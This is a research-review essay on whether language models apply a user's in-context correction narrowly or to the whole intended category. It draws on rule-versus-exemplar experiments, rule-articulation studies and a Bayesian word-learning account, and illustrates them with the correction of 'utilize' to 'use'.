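# Do language models generalize from a single correction? Instance-level and category-level learning in context

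## What a correction is and how far it can reach

A language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants and coding agents, writes by continuing the text it is given. When a user objects to something the model wrote, the objection becomes part of that text and can affect everything the model writes afterwards. The effect may be limited to the one thing the user pointed to or extend to other things of the same kind. Researchers disagree about which happens, and partly about how to find out.

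Suppose a user asks a model for a project report, and the draft contains the sentence "The team will utilize the new software." The user replies: change "utilize" to "use". The model does so, and the user asks for the next page. The message fits at least four readings, and each leads to a different next page. From narrowest to broadest:

1. This occurrence. The user disliked the word in that sentence. The model fixes the sentence and goes on writing "utilize" wherever it would have done so anyway.
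2. This word everywhere. The model writes "use" from now on, but "commence" and "assist" still turn up.
3. Inflated verbs that have a plain equivalent. The model also writes "begin" for "commence" and "help" for "assist".
4. All formal wording. The model does all of that, and also swaps "in the event of" for "if", drops "shall" and loosens its sentences generally.

The US government's *Plain Language Guide Series* supports the inflated-verb reading. Its table of simpler substitutes for complex words lists "use" for "utilize", along with "begin" for "commence", "help" for "assist" and "carry out" for "implement". But the table also includes substitutes that don't involve verbs, such as "you" for "addressee" and "if" for "in the event of". A user who works from that guide may well mean something closer to the broadest reading, and would type the same correction.

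### The terms

A correction is a message in which the user says that something the model produced was wrong, with or without giving a replacement or a reason. The corrected instance is the word, answer or action the user called wrong, here the "utilize" in that one sentence. The scope is the set of cases to which the user meant the correction to apply. If the user meant inflated verbs, then "commence" and "assist" are siblings, which are other members of the intended category that the user did not mention.

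Suppose a user corrects "utilize" and wants the model to avoid similar words too. The model's generalization is instance-level if it fixes one or every "utilize" but keeps writing "commence", and category-level if it also switches to "begin".

Near-scope cases resemble the corrected instance but lie outside the correction's scope. For example, "implement" is in the government's table, and in a report on a building project, "implement the plan" can become "carry out the plan". But in a software manual, "the class implements the interface" is near-scope, because "implements" is a technical term there and "the class carries out the interface" is nonsense. A quotation in which somebody else wrote "utilize" is also near-scope, since the user presumably doesn't want the model to edit other people's words. The term "near-scope" comes from *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024), which found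 that the models of that time, given feedback in the prompt, tended to apply it where it did not belong. One piece of feedback was to answer specific Python coding questions with code and no explanation. A request for a queue class in Python was in scope. A question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing was near-scope, because it mentions Python but a snippet of code would not answer it.

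Under-generalization means applying a correction to fewer cases than the user intended, and over-generalization means applying it to more. A model that replaces "commence" over-generalizes if the user disliked only the word they corrected, but does the right thing if the user disliked that type of word. We can't tell which is true from the model's output alone. A model can also make both mistakes at once, by leaving "commence" alone and rewriting the quotation.

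One could call the narrowest behaviour "patching the token", which means replacing only the token or tokens that spell "utilize" at the place the user named. Tokens are the pieces in which a model reads and writes text. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* explains that a token can be as short as one character or as long as a whole word, and that the same word can become different tokens depending on its spelling, capitalization and surrounding text, as with "red" and "Red". Taken literally, then, such a patch might not carry over to "Utilize" at the start of a sentence.

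A correction within a conversation works through in-context learning, in which a model changes its behaviour because of text in its current input, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training sets). Much of the research uses the term more narrowly, for prompts that list several worked examples ("hello" with "bonjour", "thank you" with "merci") and then give a new input ("goodbye") for the model to complete. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* that this is a small part of a larger ability, which also covers following instructions, learning from explanations and working out what a pronoun refers to. Learning from a correction belongs to this larger ability but fits the narrower definition poorly, because the user gives one pair instead of several, the pair consists of a wrong output and a right one, and nothing marks which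 later words count as new inputs.

A correction in the prompt leaves the model's stored weights unchanged, but its effect can be described as a temporary change to them. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed that when a transformer block (the repeated unit of most language models) processes a prompt with some context, the result is mathematically the same as if it had processed the prompt without the context but with altered weights in one of its layers. In this sense, a correction does retrain the model a little. But the altered weights describe only a single computation, and the effect ends once the correction drops out of the input.

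### Forms of correction

Users word their corrections differently, and the wording decides how much of the scope the model has to guess.

| Form | The user's message | What the model still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rejection | "Not 'utilize'." | Which word to write instead, what was wrong with this one, and how far the objection goes |
| Replacement | "Change 'utilize' to 'use'." | What was wrong, and how far the objection goes |
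| Replacement with a reason | "Change 'utilize' to 'use', it sounds stiff." | Whether stiff verbs are the problem or stiff wording of every kind |
| Stated rule | "Prefer plain verbs to inflated ones." | Which verbs count as inflated, and what to do with quotations and technical terms |

A replacement gives more information than it seems to. "Utilize" and "use" mean nearly the same thing and differ mainly in length and formality, so a model can guess from the pair that formality was the problem. It can't guess this from a bare rejection, because the user might have thought the word inaccurate. A stated rule names the category and leaves only its edges to judgement, which makes it a natural baseline for the other three kinds of correction.

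A message that implies doubt without asserting a defect is weaker than any of these. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that tests coding agents on sessions with a simulated user, calls such a message a nudge and counts it as a fifth of an explicit correction when it adds up how much steering an agent needed. Nudges fall outside the definition of a correction above because the user does not say that anything was wrong, though the distinction must be blurry in practice.

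The form of a correction affects how well a model repairs even the corrected instance. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took a strong model's answers to difficult questions, mostly in mathematics and code, and had another model plant an error in each, for example by changing the name of a software library. They then asked two models to improve the altered answers. Gemini-3-Flash, the larger of the two, repaired 86.3% of the errors with no feedback, 89.7% when told only that something was wrong, 92.8% when told what the problem was, and 95.6% when told how to fix it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B repaired 49.2%, 59.5%, about 66% and 80.8%. More explicit feedback helped both models, but it helped the weaker one far more. These scores cover only the answer that the feedback was about, so they don't show whether a model would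 apply the correction to other cases of the same kind.

### Where the effect of a correction can last

The effect of a correction can last in the conversation, in an external memory, or in the model's weights. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that improve models through feedback in plain language, makes much the same distinction. Feedback that a model uses while it answers affects a single episode. Storing the feedback in memory can extend its effect to later episodes, and training on it changes all future interactions.

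An external memory is text that a program stores outside the model and puts back into the input later. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, every session begins with a fresh context window (the text the model can take into account at once). The agent writes notes based on the user's corrections and preferences, and the software loads them when the next session starts. OpenAI describes a similar aim for ChatGPT's memory. If a user mentions being vegetarian once, later suggestions should respect that. The model still uses in-context learning to apply the notes, because they return as ordinary input. But somebody, usually the model, has to choose a scope when writing each note. "The user changed 'utilize' to 'use' in the June report" and "the user prefers plain verbs" could both be reasonable notes on the same exchange. The next session may have only the note to go on, and Tayal and colleagues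 warn that a mistake in a poor note carries over.

Without a good note, the user may have to start over in the next conversation. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions of programmers working with coding agents. They looked for episodes in which the programmer's messages showed that the agent had departed from what the programmer asked for or wanted. When a session had such an episode, the probability that the next session in the same project also had one was 0.519. When it didn't, the probability was 0.336. This pattern would arise if corrections were lost when the conversation ended, but also if some projects were harder than others, and the two figures can't distinguish these explanations.

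Training on corrections raises a different problem, because the same weights usually serve every user. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge which pieces of negative feedback in logs of real conversations should apply to every user who asks the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% should. As an example of feedback that shouldn't, they give a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The request is good feedback within that conversation, but training on it would lead the model to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

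Of the three places, the conversation is the cleanest for studying generalization, because the model works from the user's own words rather than an interpretation of them introduced by a note or training procedure. Memory and training are most useful as comparisons.

### How often users correct models

The most detailed record of corrections at work comes from programming. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from open-source developers who installed a tool that logs their exchanges with coding agents and links those exchanges to the code the developers finally keep. The April 2026 release held 6,000 sessions and more than 63,000 user prompts. By September it had grown to almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 prompts, from 589 users and 707 public projects.

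Baumann and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a timeline of each session's prompts, replies, agent actions and resulting code, and had it assign the user one of four personas. An "expert nitpicker" keeps a stable goal and corrects the agent's execution in precise detail. A "vague requester" leaves most decisions to the agent, a "mind changer" changes the goal midway, and "other" covers everyone else. The expert nitpicker was the most common persona, and made up 36.7% even of the sessions in which the agent wrote practically all of the code.

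These labels are rough. Two human annotators working independently agreed on 71 of 90 sessions, and GPT-5.4 matched the final human label on 69 of 100 test cases. GPT-5.4 was also instructed to prefer "expert nitpicker" to "other" for users with specific technical demands, even if they seldom corrected anything. So the persona shows that many users are exacting, but it is weaker evidence of how often they make corrections.

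Counting individual messages gives a more direct answer. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by redirecting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. Tang and colleagues cite a share of 41% from the April data. A small model also assigned these labels, and it agreed with human judgement on whether a message was pushback in 79% of test cases. The redirection category includes changes of mind, such as "actually, let's do X instead", which don't imply that the agent made a mistake. The true rate of corrections is therefore probably somewhat below 46%, at least among these users, who are early adopters and chose to publish their logs. The labels don't record how broadly users meant their corrections to apply, or how broadly the agent applied them.

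Outside programming, the evidence is older and more limited. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, examined 223 English conversations with chat models of the time and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them. Users told the model outright that it was wrong in only 31 of the 101, and in 18 of those they also gave information about the error or the fix. More often, they rephrased their request or asked for clarification. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations and found that feedback, broadly defined, made up more than half of what users wrote in the later turns.

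### Four views of what a model does with a correction

One view is that models match by similarity, so they are more likely to change a new word the more it and its surroundings resemble the corrected "utilize", whatever category the user had in mind. Another is that models infer the category by weighing how probable each reading makes the user's message, then apply the most likely reading to other words in that category, such as "commence". A third is that the correction leaves its scope open, because a single changed word fits all four readings. Some researchers think the failure comes after the inference, because a model can correctly describe the user's preference for plain verbs and still write "commence" on the next page.

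## The view that models generalize by similarity to the corrected example

Language models are good at continuing patterns in their input, and on the similarity view they use corrections the same way. A correction of "utilize" would then carry over easily to the next "utilize", less easily to "utilization", and hardly at all to "commence", which differs in both spelling and meaning.

This view is attractive mainly because it explains two opposite mistakes with one mechanism. The model leaves "commence" alone because it looks unlike the corrected word, "utilize", and rewrites a quotation containing "utilize" because the word matches. If the model had instead inferred the category of inflated verbs, each mistake would need a separate explanation. The similarity view also assumes less, because it doesn't require the model to work out what the user was objecting to.

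But the similarity view can't be tested until its supporters say which features a model compares. "Commence" resembles "utilize" in that both are formal verbs with plain equivalents, and if that similarity is the one that matters, the similarity view makes the same predictions as the category view. Supporters usually borrow an answer from psychology, that the model compares all or most features.

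### The partial-exposure test

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, designed an experiment to test that answer. They distinguish two ways of judging a new case. Rule-based generalization uses only the few features needed to separate the categories. Exemplar-based generalization uses the case's overall similarity to examples the learner has seen, so many or all features count. These are two ends of a scale, and psychologists have found both in people. Neither is always better, since an exemplar-based learner struggles with new combinations of familiar features, while a rule-based one tends to apply its rule to exceptions too.

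In the partial-exposure test, every item has two features. The first is A or B and the second is X or W. The learner sees AX, AW and BW with their labels, and then has to label BX, a combination it hasn't seen. In a version for language models, the first feature is a colour, the second is a shape, and the labels are nonsense words:

| Item | Label | What it shares with the blue triangle |
|---|---|---|
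| Red triangle (AX) | hib | Shape |
| Red square (AW) | hib | Nothing |
| Blue square (BW) | fep | Colour |
| Blue triangle (BX) | ? | |

A rule-based learner looks for the simplest rule that fits the three labels. Shape can't be the rule, because one square is a hib and the other is a fep. Colour fits all three, so the blue triangle must be a fep. An exemplar-based learner instead compares the blue triangle with each labelled item. The triangle shares one feature with a hib and one with a fep, so the learner should give each answer about half the time.

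The red square separates the two learners. It lets the rule-based learner discard shape, which would otherwise explain the labels as well as colour does. It does not help the exemplar-based learner, because it has nothing in common with the blue triangle. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, people typically answer by the rule.

An even split could also mean that the learner failed to learn what the labels meant. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore also tested learners that had seen only the two squares. Rule-based and exemplar-based learners should both call the blue triangle a fep in this case, since colour is the only thing it shares with either square. Adding the red triangle should make no difference to a rule-based learner, but should lower an exemplar-based learner's rate of "fep" answers from 100% towards 50%. The size of the drop measures how exemplar-based the learner is.

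### Small transformers and large language models

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran this test on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Though dated, their results are still the clearest evidence for the similarity view and some of the best evidence against it.

They first trained small transformers from scratch on artificial items, each a string of numbers whose two halves served as the two features. They compared two ways of giving the model the three kinds of labelled item. In one experiment, the model learned the labels during training, which stored them in its weights. It then labelled the unseen combination by the rule every time. In the other, the model first practised reading labels from its input, on sequences that either strategy would solve equally well, and then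 saw the three kinds of item only in its input. It split its answers evenly between the two candidate labels. The input also included items with a third label, which the model could have chosen if it had been guessing at random, so the even split reflected the unseen combination's equal resemblance to items with each candidate label.

When nothing in its training favoured rules, a transformer generalized from information in its context in a purely exemplar-based way. This half of the result supports the similarity view, because a correction in a conversation is also information in the context.

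The other half came from language models trained on large amounts of web text. Chan and colleagues gave them sentences about coloured shapes like those in the table, with each labelled sentence repeated six times in shuffled order. Such models may already prefer one feature, so the researchers also ran a control without the third item, in which the 70-billion-parameter model leaned towards colour. They then measured how much more often each model used a feature when the third item supported it than in the control. The 70-billion-parameter model shifted towards colour when colour was the rule and towards shape when shape was the rule, which a pure exemplar-based learner would not do. A 7-billion-parameter model shifted less, and a 1-billion-parameter model hardly at all.

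This counts against the similarity view, at least for the models people actually correct, which learned from language and are mostly far larger than the smallest one here. Another experiment suggests why the two sets of results differ. When Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences in which the rule always gave the right answer for the unseen combination, it followed the rule in context every time. Making the small models bigger without changing their training data did not have this effect. So similarity looks like a default that training can replace, and Chan and colleagues suspect that training on ordinary language, which is full of rule-like structure, replaces it in models that are large enough.

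A large model won't necessarily find the rule behind a correction. The 70-billion-parameter model was only partly rule-based, even with eighteen labelled sentences that included the ones ruling out the wrong feature. A user who changes "utilize" to "use" gives the model no second case, like the red square, to show that, say, formality matters and spelling doesn't.

The contrast between weights and context hasn't held up well either. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024), Hu, Tang and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to add numbers from 0 to 99. When they trained it on a random 70% of the sums, it got all the others right. They then withheld only a block of 441 sums in which both numbers were close to 50. The model now had more training data, yet it failed on sums in the middle of the block while still solving those near the edges, where similar sums remained in the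 training data. Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 had such gaps too. A model that had learned how to add would not have them, so learning in the weights was exemplar-based here. More recently, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reported that large models can generalize surprisingly narrowly from further training, and sometimes generalize better from the same information in context. Whether learning in the weights or in context is more rule-based seems to depend on the task and the model.

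### Stating a rule and predicting a new case

Another way to look for a rule is to ask the model to state it. *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one short list of digits into another. One rule replaces the first two numbers with the sum of the second and third, so that 3, 4, 7 becomes 11, 11, 7. Others copy, swap or overwrite numbers, or multiply one and add a constant. The model sees a few examples, usually five, of lists before and after the change. It then has to either state the rule or work out what a new list would become.

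If models solved the second task by finding the rule and applying it, they should do about as well on the first. Mostly they did much worse. These are the shares of correct answers for lists of three and eight numbers:

| Model | States the rule (3) | Predicts a new case (3) | States the rule (8) | Predicts a new case (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
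| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The gap is large for short lists but reverses for two of the models on long ones, where there are more chances to make a mistake in applying the rule. Li and colleagues found a similar gap when they presented the same rules as trading problems, code or changes to strings of letters. When they added examples one at a time, the models usually predicted the new case correctly before they could state the rule, which is the opposite of the order we would expect if the prediction depended on the rule.

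Stating a rule may just be harder than making a correct prediction. Li and colleagues tried to exclude this possibility by altering one of three examples so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 74% at stating the rule and by 77% at predicting, and Claude 3.5's fell by 81% and 66%. The researchers took the similar falls to mean that neither task was much easier than the other to get right by guessing. The test shows that both tasks depend on the examples, but it seems to exclude the possibility only in part, because a stated rule has to be right for every possible list, whereas many wrong rules give the right prediction for a single list.

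Li and colleagues then tested the effect of similarity directly. They called an example a neighbour of the new list if every number in it was within a set distance of the number in the same position. For lists of five numbers and a distance of one, GPT-4o predicted 66% of new cases correctly from five random examples and 84% when all five were neighbours. It predicted only 49% correctly when no number in any example was within that distance of the number in the same position. Accuracy was highest with neighbours and lowest with these distant examples for every type of puzzle and every number of examples they tried.

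Nearby examples therefore explain some of the success, but not all of it. A model that only matched similar cases should do very badly without nearby examples, and GPT-4o still got about half of the answers right without them. Nearby examples also can't have helped through simple copying. In Li and colleagues' illustration, the nearby example turns 3, 3, 7 into 10, 10, 7, but the right answer for the new list, 3, 4, 7, is 11, 11, 7. The model has to adjust the example's output, so it needs some idea of how the output changes with the input. "Add seven to the middle number", for example, is the wrong rule, but it works for both lists because both end in seven. Nearby examples make narrow rules like this one work, so their advantage fits either pure similarity or a rule that is too narrow.

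Li and colleagues took puzzles that GPT-4o had solved with the help of similar examples and tested it on more lists that followed the same rule. Its accuracy could exceed 90% on lists very similar to the solved one, but it fell steadily as the lists became less similar. In one test, it was around 50% over the full range. If corrections work similarly, a model that has switched from "commence" to "begin" one paragraph after a correction may still write "endeavour" in a different kind of document. Models also did best when the examples and the new case had the same format, and did worse when they had to apply a rule from one format to another, for example from lists of numbers to trading problems.

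### Whether an unstated rule is an unused rule

Li and colleagues concluded that language models are poor at reasoning with rules. That goes further than their evidence, because a model that fails to state a rule may still be following one. Most English speakers say "a big red ball" and never "a red big ball", but few could state the rule they are following.

Some of what models do may be hard to put into words in the same way. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, had one model label texts according to an instruction, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model saw only the texts and labels and had to write an instruction that would have produced them. The researchers then used the new instruction to label other texts and checked whether the labels matched those from the original instruction. They tested about 1,200 concepts.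 The labels matched well for concepts that depended on a local pattern, like the surprise ending, but not for others, such as "comic voice", and the researchers project that even much larger models would struggle with these. A correction like "this doesn't sound like me" could easily involve a concept of that kind, so asking the model to state the user's preference would be a poor test of whether the model had learned it.

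This excuse doesn't help much with *MIRAGE*, though, because a rule like "Replace the first two numbers with the sum of the last two" is easy to state. A better defence is that the models had a rule but not the one they stated. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) compared models' direct predictions with the predictions that followed from the rules they stated. It gave four models from 2024 and early 2025 either 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to leave only one possible rule. Direct predictions were right 67% to 83% of the time, while the stated rules were right 50% to 63% of the time, little better than chance. The stated rules also got wrong about a third or more of the cases that the same model had predicted correctly.

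The models' direct predictions did not come from their stated rules. The items had seven or eight attributes, of which at most four mattered, but the models listed between 6.6 and 7.5 as relevant on average and never named exactly the right set. One would expect an exemplar-based learner to list nearly every attribute when asked to describe its own behaviour, but one would expect the same from a cautious model that errs toward including too much. The study can't separate these two explanations.

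For this reason, purely behavioural tests such as partial exposure give better evidence about whether a model used a rule. They use cases where a rule and overall similarity predict different answers, so the model doesn't have to explain its answer.

### Whether the gap has closed in newer models

*MIRAGE* did not include reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because Li and colleagues couldn't get enough access to o1, OpenAI's first such model. The best later evidence on reasoning models comes from *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which tested OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on a different set of 480 puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change and has to make the same change to a new grid. The models gave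 both the new grid and the rule for the change. In over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, the grid followed from the stated rule, whether or not that rule was correct.

However, the rule was often not the intended one. With the grids written out as numbers, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people who saw them as pictures. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples for an unintended reason, compared with about 7% for people (some of whose rules were too unclear to classify). One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. That rule fits every example but gives the wrong answer for the new grid.

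When the models got the puzzles as images, the gap reversed, and all three stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. For o3, the rates were 40.0% and 29.2%. Beger and colleagues attributed much of the difficulty to vision, since the models often misjudged even the size of the grid.

Results from 2026 are mixed. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash, in a text adventure. The right weapon for defeating a guardian, or the right sequence of steps, depends on the guardian's class and role, and accounts of earlier adventures contain enough information to work out the rule. Models that stated the rule better also tended to win in fewer attempts, with a correlation of 0.54 across models and tasks, compared with 0.85 for the seven human players. But some models, especially Gemini, did fairly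 well on tasks where they could say almost nothing correct about the rule.

Zheng and colleagues varied how many informative accounts the models saw and found signs of both kinds of generalization in the same models. On several tasks, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B improved until they had just enough accounts to determine the rule, then stopped improving, as one would expect if they were using the rule. On one task with a more complicated rule, they did best with too few accounts to determine it and got worse as they saw more. Their success rate on that task tracked the odds of picking the right weapon at random from those already mentioned, which suggests that they were choosing from what they had seen.

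In tasks that combine images and text, *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) reports that models with more accurate rules also answer more accurately. None of these studies repeats *MIRAGE* on a reasoning model, so they can't show how far the gap it found has shrunk. The evidence suggests that the gap had mostly closed for strong reasoning models on text puzzles by 2025, but that it persists in some smaller or older models and on harder rules. This weakens the similarity view considerably, because the best evidence for it came from models that couldn't describe what they were doing.

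### Examples that include a correction

The examples in all of these experiments contain only right answers, while a correction also includes a wrong one. *Corrective In-Context Learning* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) examined whether models can learn from pairs of wrong and right answers, which makes it the closest of these studies to a user correcting a model.

The researchers tested four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on 17 text-classification datasets, covering tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive or what a news story is about. Each prompt had eight example texts, each followed by the label the model had predicted for it earlier and then the correct label. The prompt ended with a new text and the model's first guess, and the model had to supply the correct label. The researchers varied how many of the eight first guesses were wrong, from none to all,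 and compared the results with ordinary prompts that showed the same texts with only their correct labels.

The researchers had hoped that seeing the mistakes would help the model. When the examples contained no wrong guesses, the two kinds of prompt did equally well, because the model only had to repeat its guess. When at least a quarter of the examples were corrections, results were significantly worse overall, and when all eight were, scores collapsed. On news topics, Llama-3.1's score (out of 100) fell from 87.3 with no corrections to 83.0 with half, 56.0 with three quarters and 13.5 with all eight. It scored 83.6 with ordinary prompts containing the same texts as the all-correction prompts.

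Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute this to confusion, but a confused model should score near 50 on a task with two equally common labels, and these models scored far lower. On film reviews with two labels, Llama-3.1 scored 86.0 with ordinary prompts and 12.9 when every example was a correction. Qwen2.5 scored 90.6 and 9.9. If a model's first guess is right about 86% of the time and it always switches to the other label, it will be right about 14% of the time. Both models' scores with corrections are very close to what constant switching would produce.

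The models probably did generalize very broadly from the corrections, but they learned that the first guess is always wrong, which was true in all eight examples. The scores when fewer of the first guesses were wrong also fit this explanation. On a dataset with 14 topics, Llama-3.1 did better with corrections than without (86.6 against 81.6) when three quarters of the first guesses were wrong, and its score collapsed only when all of them were.

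This result is hard to count for or against the similarity view. Similarity of content can't explain it, because a model that compared the new review's content with that of the earlier ones would have no reason to switch every time. But the new item had the same layout as the examples, and a model that matched layouts would continue the pattern in which the second label differs from the first. A model following a rule about first guesses would give the same answers.

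An ordinary correction gives the model less opportunity to make this mistake. When a user changes "utilize" to "use" and asks for the next page, the model writes that page afresh, with no first guess in the prompt to reverse. The user has also supplied one correction rather than eight. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that larger models might behave differently, although an early trial with a 70-billion-parameter model gave similar results. They add that corrections may be more useful in tasks with several steps of reasoning. They also used labels without explanations, whereas a user can say what was wrong with the word.

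## The view that models infer the underlying category

When a client changes "utilize" to "use" in a draft, a good human editor guesses what the client dislikes and uses that guess to decide whether to change "commence" on the next page. On the category view, a capable language model does much the same, weighing the categories the correction might stand for and acting on the most likely one.

There are good reasons to expect models to infer the underlying category. They learn from text that includes style guides, edited drafts and complaints about bad writing, so they should have a fair idea of what else people dislike when they dislike "utilize". Inference can also produce some of the behaviour that seems to favour the similarity view. If it is unclear how broad the category is, a model that infers categories should change "commence" more readily than "in the event of", because "commence"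 belongs to more of the candidate categories. To tell the two views apart, we need cases where the evidence about the category changes but the similarity between the items doesn't.

The view requires only that a model's behaviour changes with the evidence roughly as it would if the model listed categories and calculated probabilities, whether or not it actually does so.

### The Bayesian account

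This idea is most developed in research on how people learn words. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) ask how a child who hears "dog" while a Dalmatian runs past could work out that the word covers poodles but not cats. From that one example, the word could mean Dalmatians, dogs, animals, spotted things, or any number of odder categories.

In their account, the learner starts with a set of candidate categories, each with a prior, which is its probability before any examples. Each category also has a likelihood, the probability of seeing these particular examples if that category is the right one. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the category's probability after the examples:

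posterior = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all candidate categories)

The likelihood depends on how the examples were picked. If they were picked at random from a category with K members, each member had a 1/K chance of being picked, so the likelihood of n examples is (1/K)ⁿ, or zero if any of them lies outside the category. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. When two categories both contain all the examples, the smaller one has the higher likelihood, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

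To judge a new item, the learner adds up the posterior probabilities of all the categories that contain it, which is called averaging over hypotheses. If several nested categories share the probability, generalization weakens gradually with distance from the examples, much as it would in an exemplar-based learner. If one category has nearly all the probability, generalization is close to rule-based.

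The prior makes generalization possible. If a learner gave every possible set of objects the same prior, the size principle would always favour the set that contains only the examples. So a model with no expectations about what users dislike should respond to a correction of "utilize" by changing only that word.

### Three Dalmatians

Xu and Tenenbaum taught 22 students made-up words from photographs. A student might see a Dalmatian labelled "fep" and then have to pick out the other feps from 24 pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. Across trials with all three kinds of object, students who had seen one example picked an average of 96% of the closest matches (such as other Dalmatians), 76% of the next closest (such as other dogs) and 9% of the more distant ones (such as other animals).

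After three Dalmatians, students still picked 95% of the closest matches, but only 16% of the next closest. If "fep" meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three examples to be Dalmatians, and the size principle quantifies that intuition. Students narrowed the meaning even though the two extra Dalmatians were consistent with "dog" and did not make a poodle look any less like a Dalmatian. Three dogs of different breeds had the opposite effect, raising the share of other dogs picked to 91%.

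Four-year-olds also narrowed the word's meaning when they saw three different Dalmatians, but not when the experimenter labelled one Dalmatian three times.

The account also predicts that the narrowing depends on who chose the examples. In a separate experiment, Xu and Tenenbaum had a teacher label all three objects for some learners. Other learners saw one labelled object and had to find two more themselves. They usually picked near-identical objects to be safe, and the experimenter confirmed their choices. Both groups ended up with essentially the same three examples, but those taught by the teacher generalized narrowly and those who chose for themselves generalized more broadly. The account predicts this difference because a learner who doesn't know the category can't pick examples to represent it.

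Later work supports these findings but makes them look less robust. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated the comparison between teacher and learner five times. Their combined results confirmed the effect but showed it to be smaller. The original study of 14 adults found a standardized difference of 1.49. In the first repetition, which analysed 195 adults, the difference was 0.17 and could have been due to chance.

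The timing of the examples also matters, which the formula does not predict. When Spencer, Perone and colleagues showed the three examples one after another instead of all together, people generalized more broadly from three Dalmatians than from one. *The Interaction of Memory and Attention in Novel Word Generalization* (Grant, Nematzadeh and Stevenson, 2016) reproduced this reversal with a computer model. The model forgot details such as the breed faster than general features such as being a dog, and it gave less attention to features it had already seen with the word.

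But the timing of the examples may not be the main cause. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (Vera, 2026) describes 12 online experiments from 2018, with 520 adults, in which the narrowing effect was large whether the examples were shown together or in sequence. When people did the three-example trials before the one-example trial, the effect disappeared for examples shown together and reversed for examples shown in sequence. Corrections also arrive one at a time, often many turns apart, so a similar order effect in language models would not be surprising.

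Vera also used these data to test how much visual similarity could explain. People extended a word to other animals 1.1% of the time after three examples of one narrow kind and 77.5% of the time after three different animals. Vera tested a learner that accepted every picture within a fixed distance of the average example, using eight trained image models to measure distance. With the best model, the learner reproduced about 67 percentage points of the 76-point increase, so similarity explains much of the change but probably not all of it.

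### A worked example with "utilize"

The same calculation applies to a correction. Suppose a user changes "utilize" to "use", and there are three candidates for what the user dislikes: the word "utilize" alone (one member), inflated verbs (20 members) or formal wording in general (200 members). Their priors are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. All of these numbers are invented.

A user might correct a model as an illustrator, who has a category in mind and picks a member of it at random to show what to avoid, or as a proofreader, who reads the draft and corrects whatever unwanted wording it contains.

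The size principle applies in the illustrator's case. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the single word, 0.6 × 1/20 = 0.03 for inflated verbs and 0.3 × 1/200 = 0.0015 for formal wording. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.1315, gives the single word the highest posterior, about 0.76, although it had the lowest prior. The posteriors for inflated verbs and formal wording are about 0.23 and 0.01.

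In the proofreader's case, "utilize" came from the draft, and the user would have corrected it under any of the three readings. The likelihoods are therefore equal, so the posteriors equal the priors, and the probability that the user meant something broader than the one word remains 0.9.

If the user also corrects "commence" and "assist", the single-word reading becomes impossible. For the illustrator, inflated verbs have a prior times likelihood of 0.6 × (1/20)³, which is 2,000 times the figure for formal wording, 0.3 × (1/200)³. For the proofreader, inflated verbs are still twice as likely as formal wording.

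| Reading | Prior | Illustrator, one correction | Proofreader, one correction | Illustrator, three corrections | Proofreader, three corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Utilize" only | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Inflated verbs | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.9995 | 0.67 |
| Formal wording | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.0005 | 0.33 |

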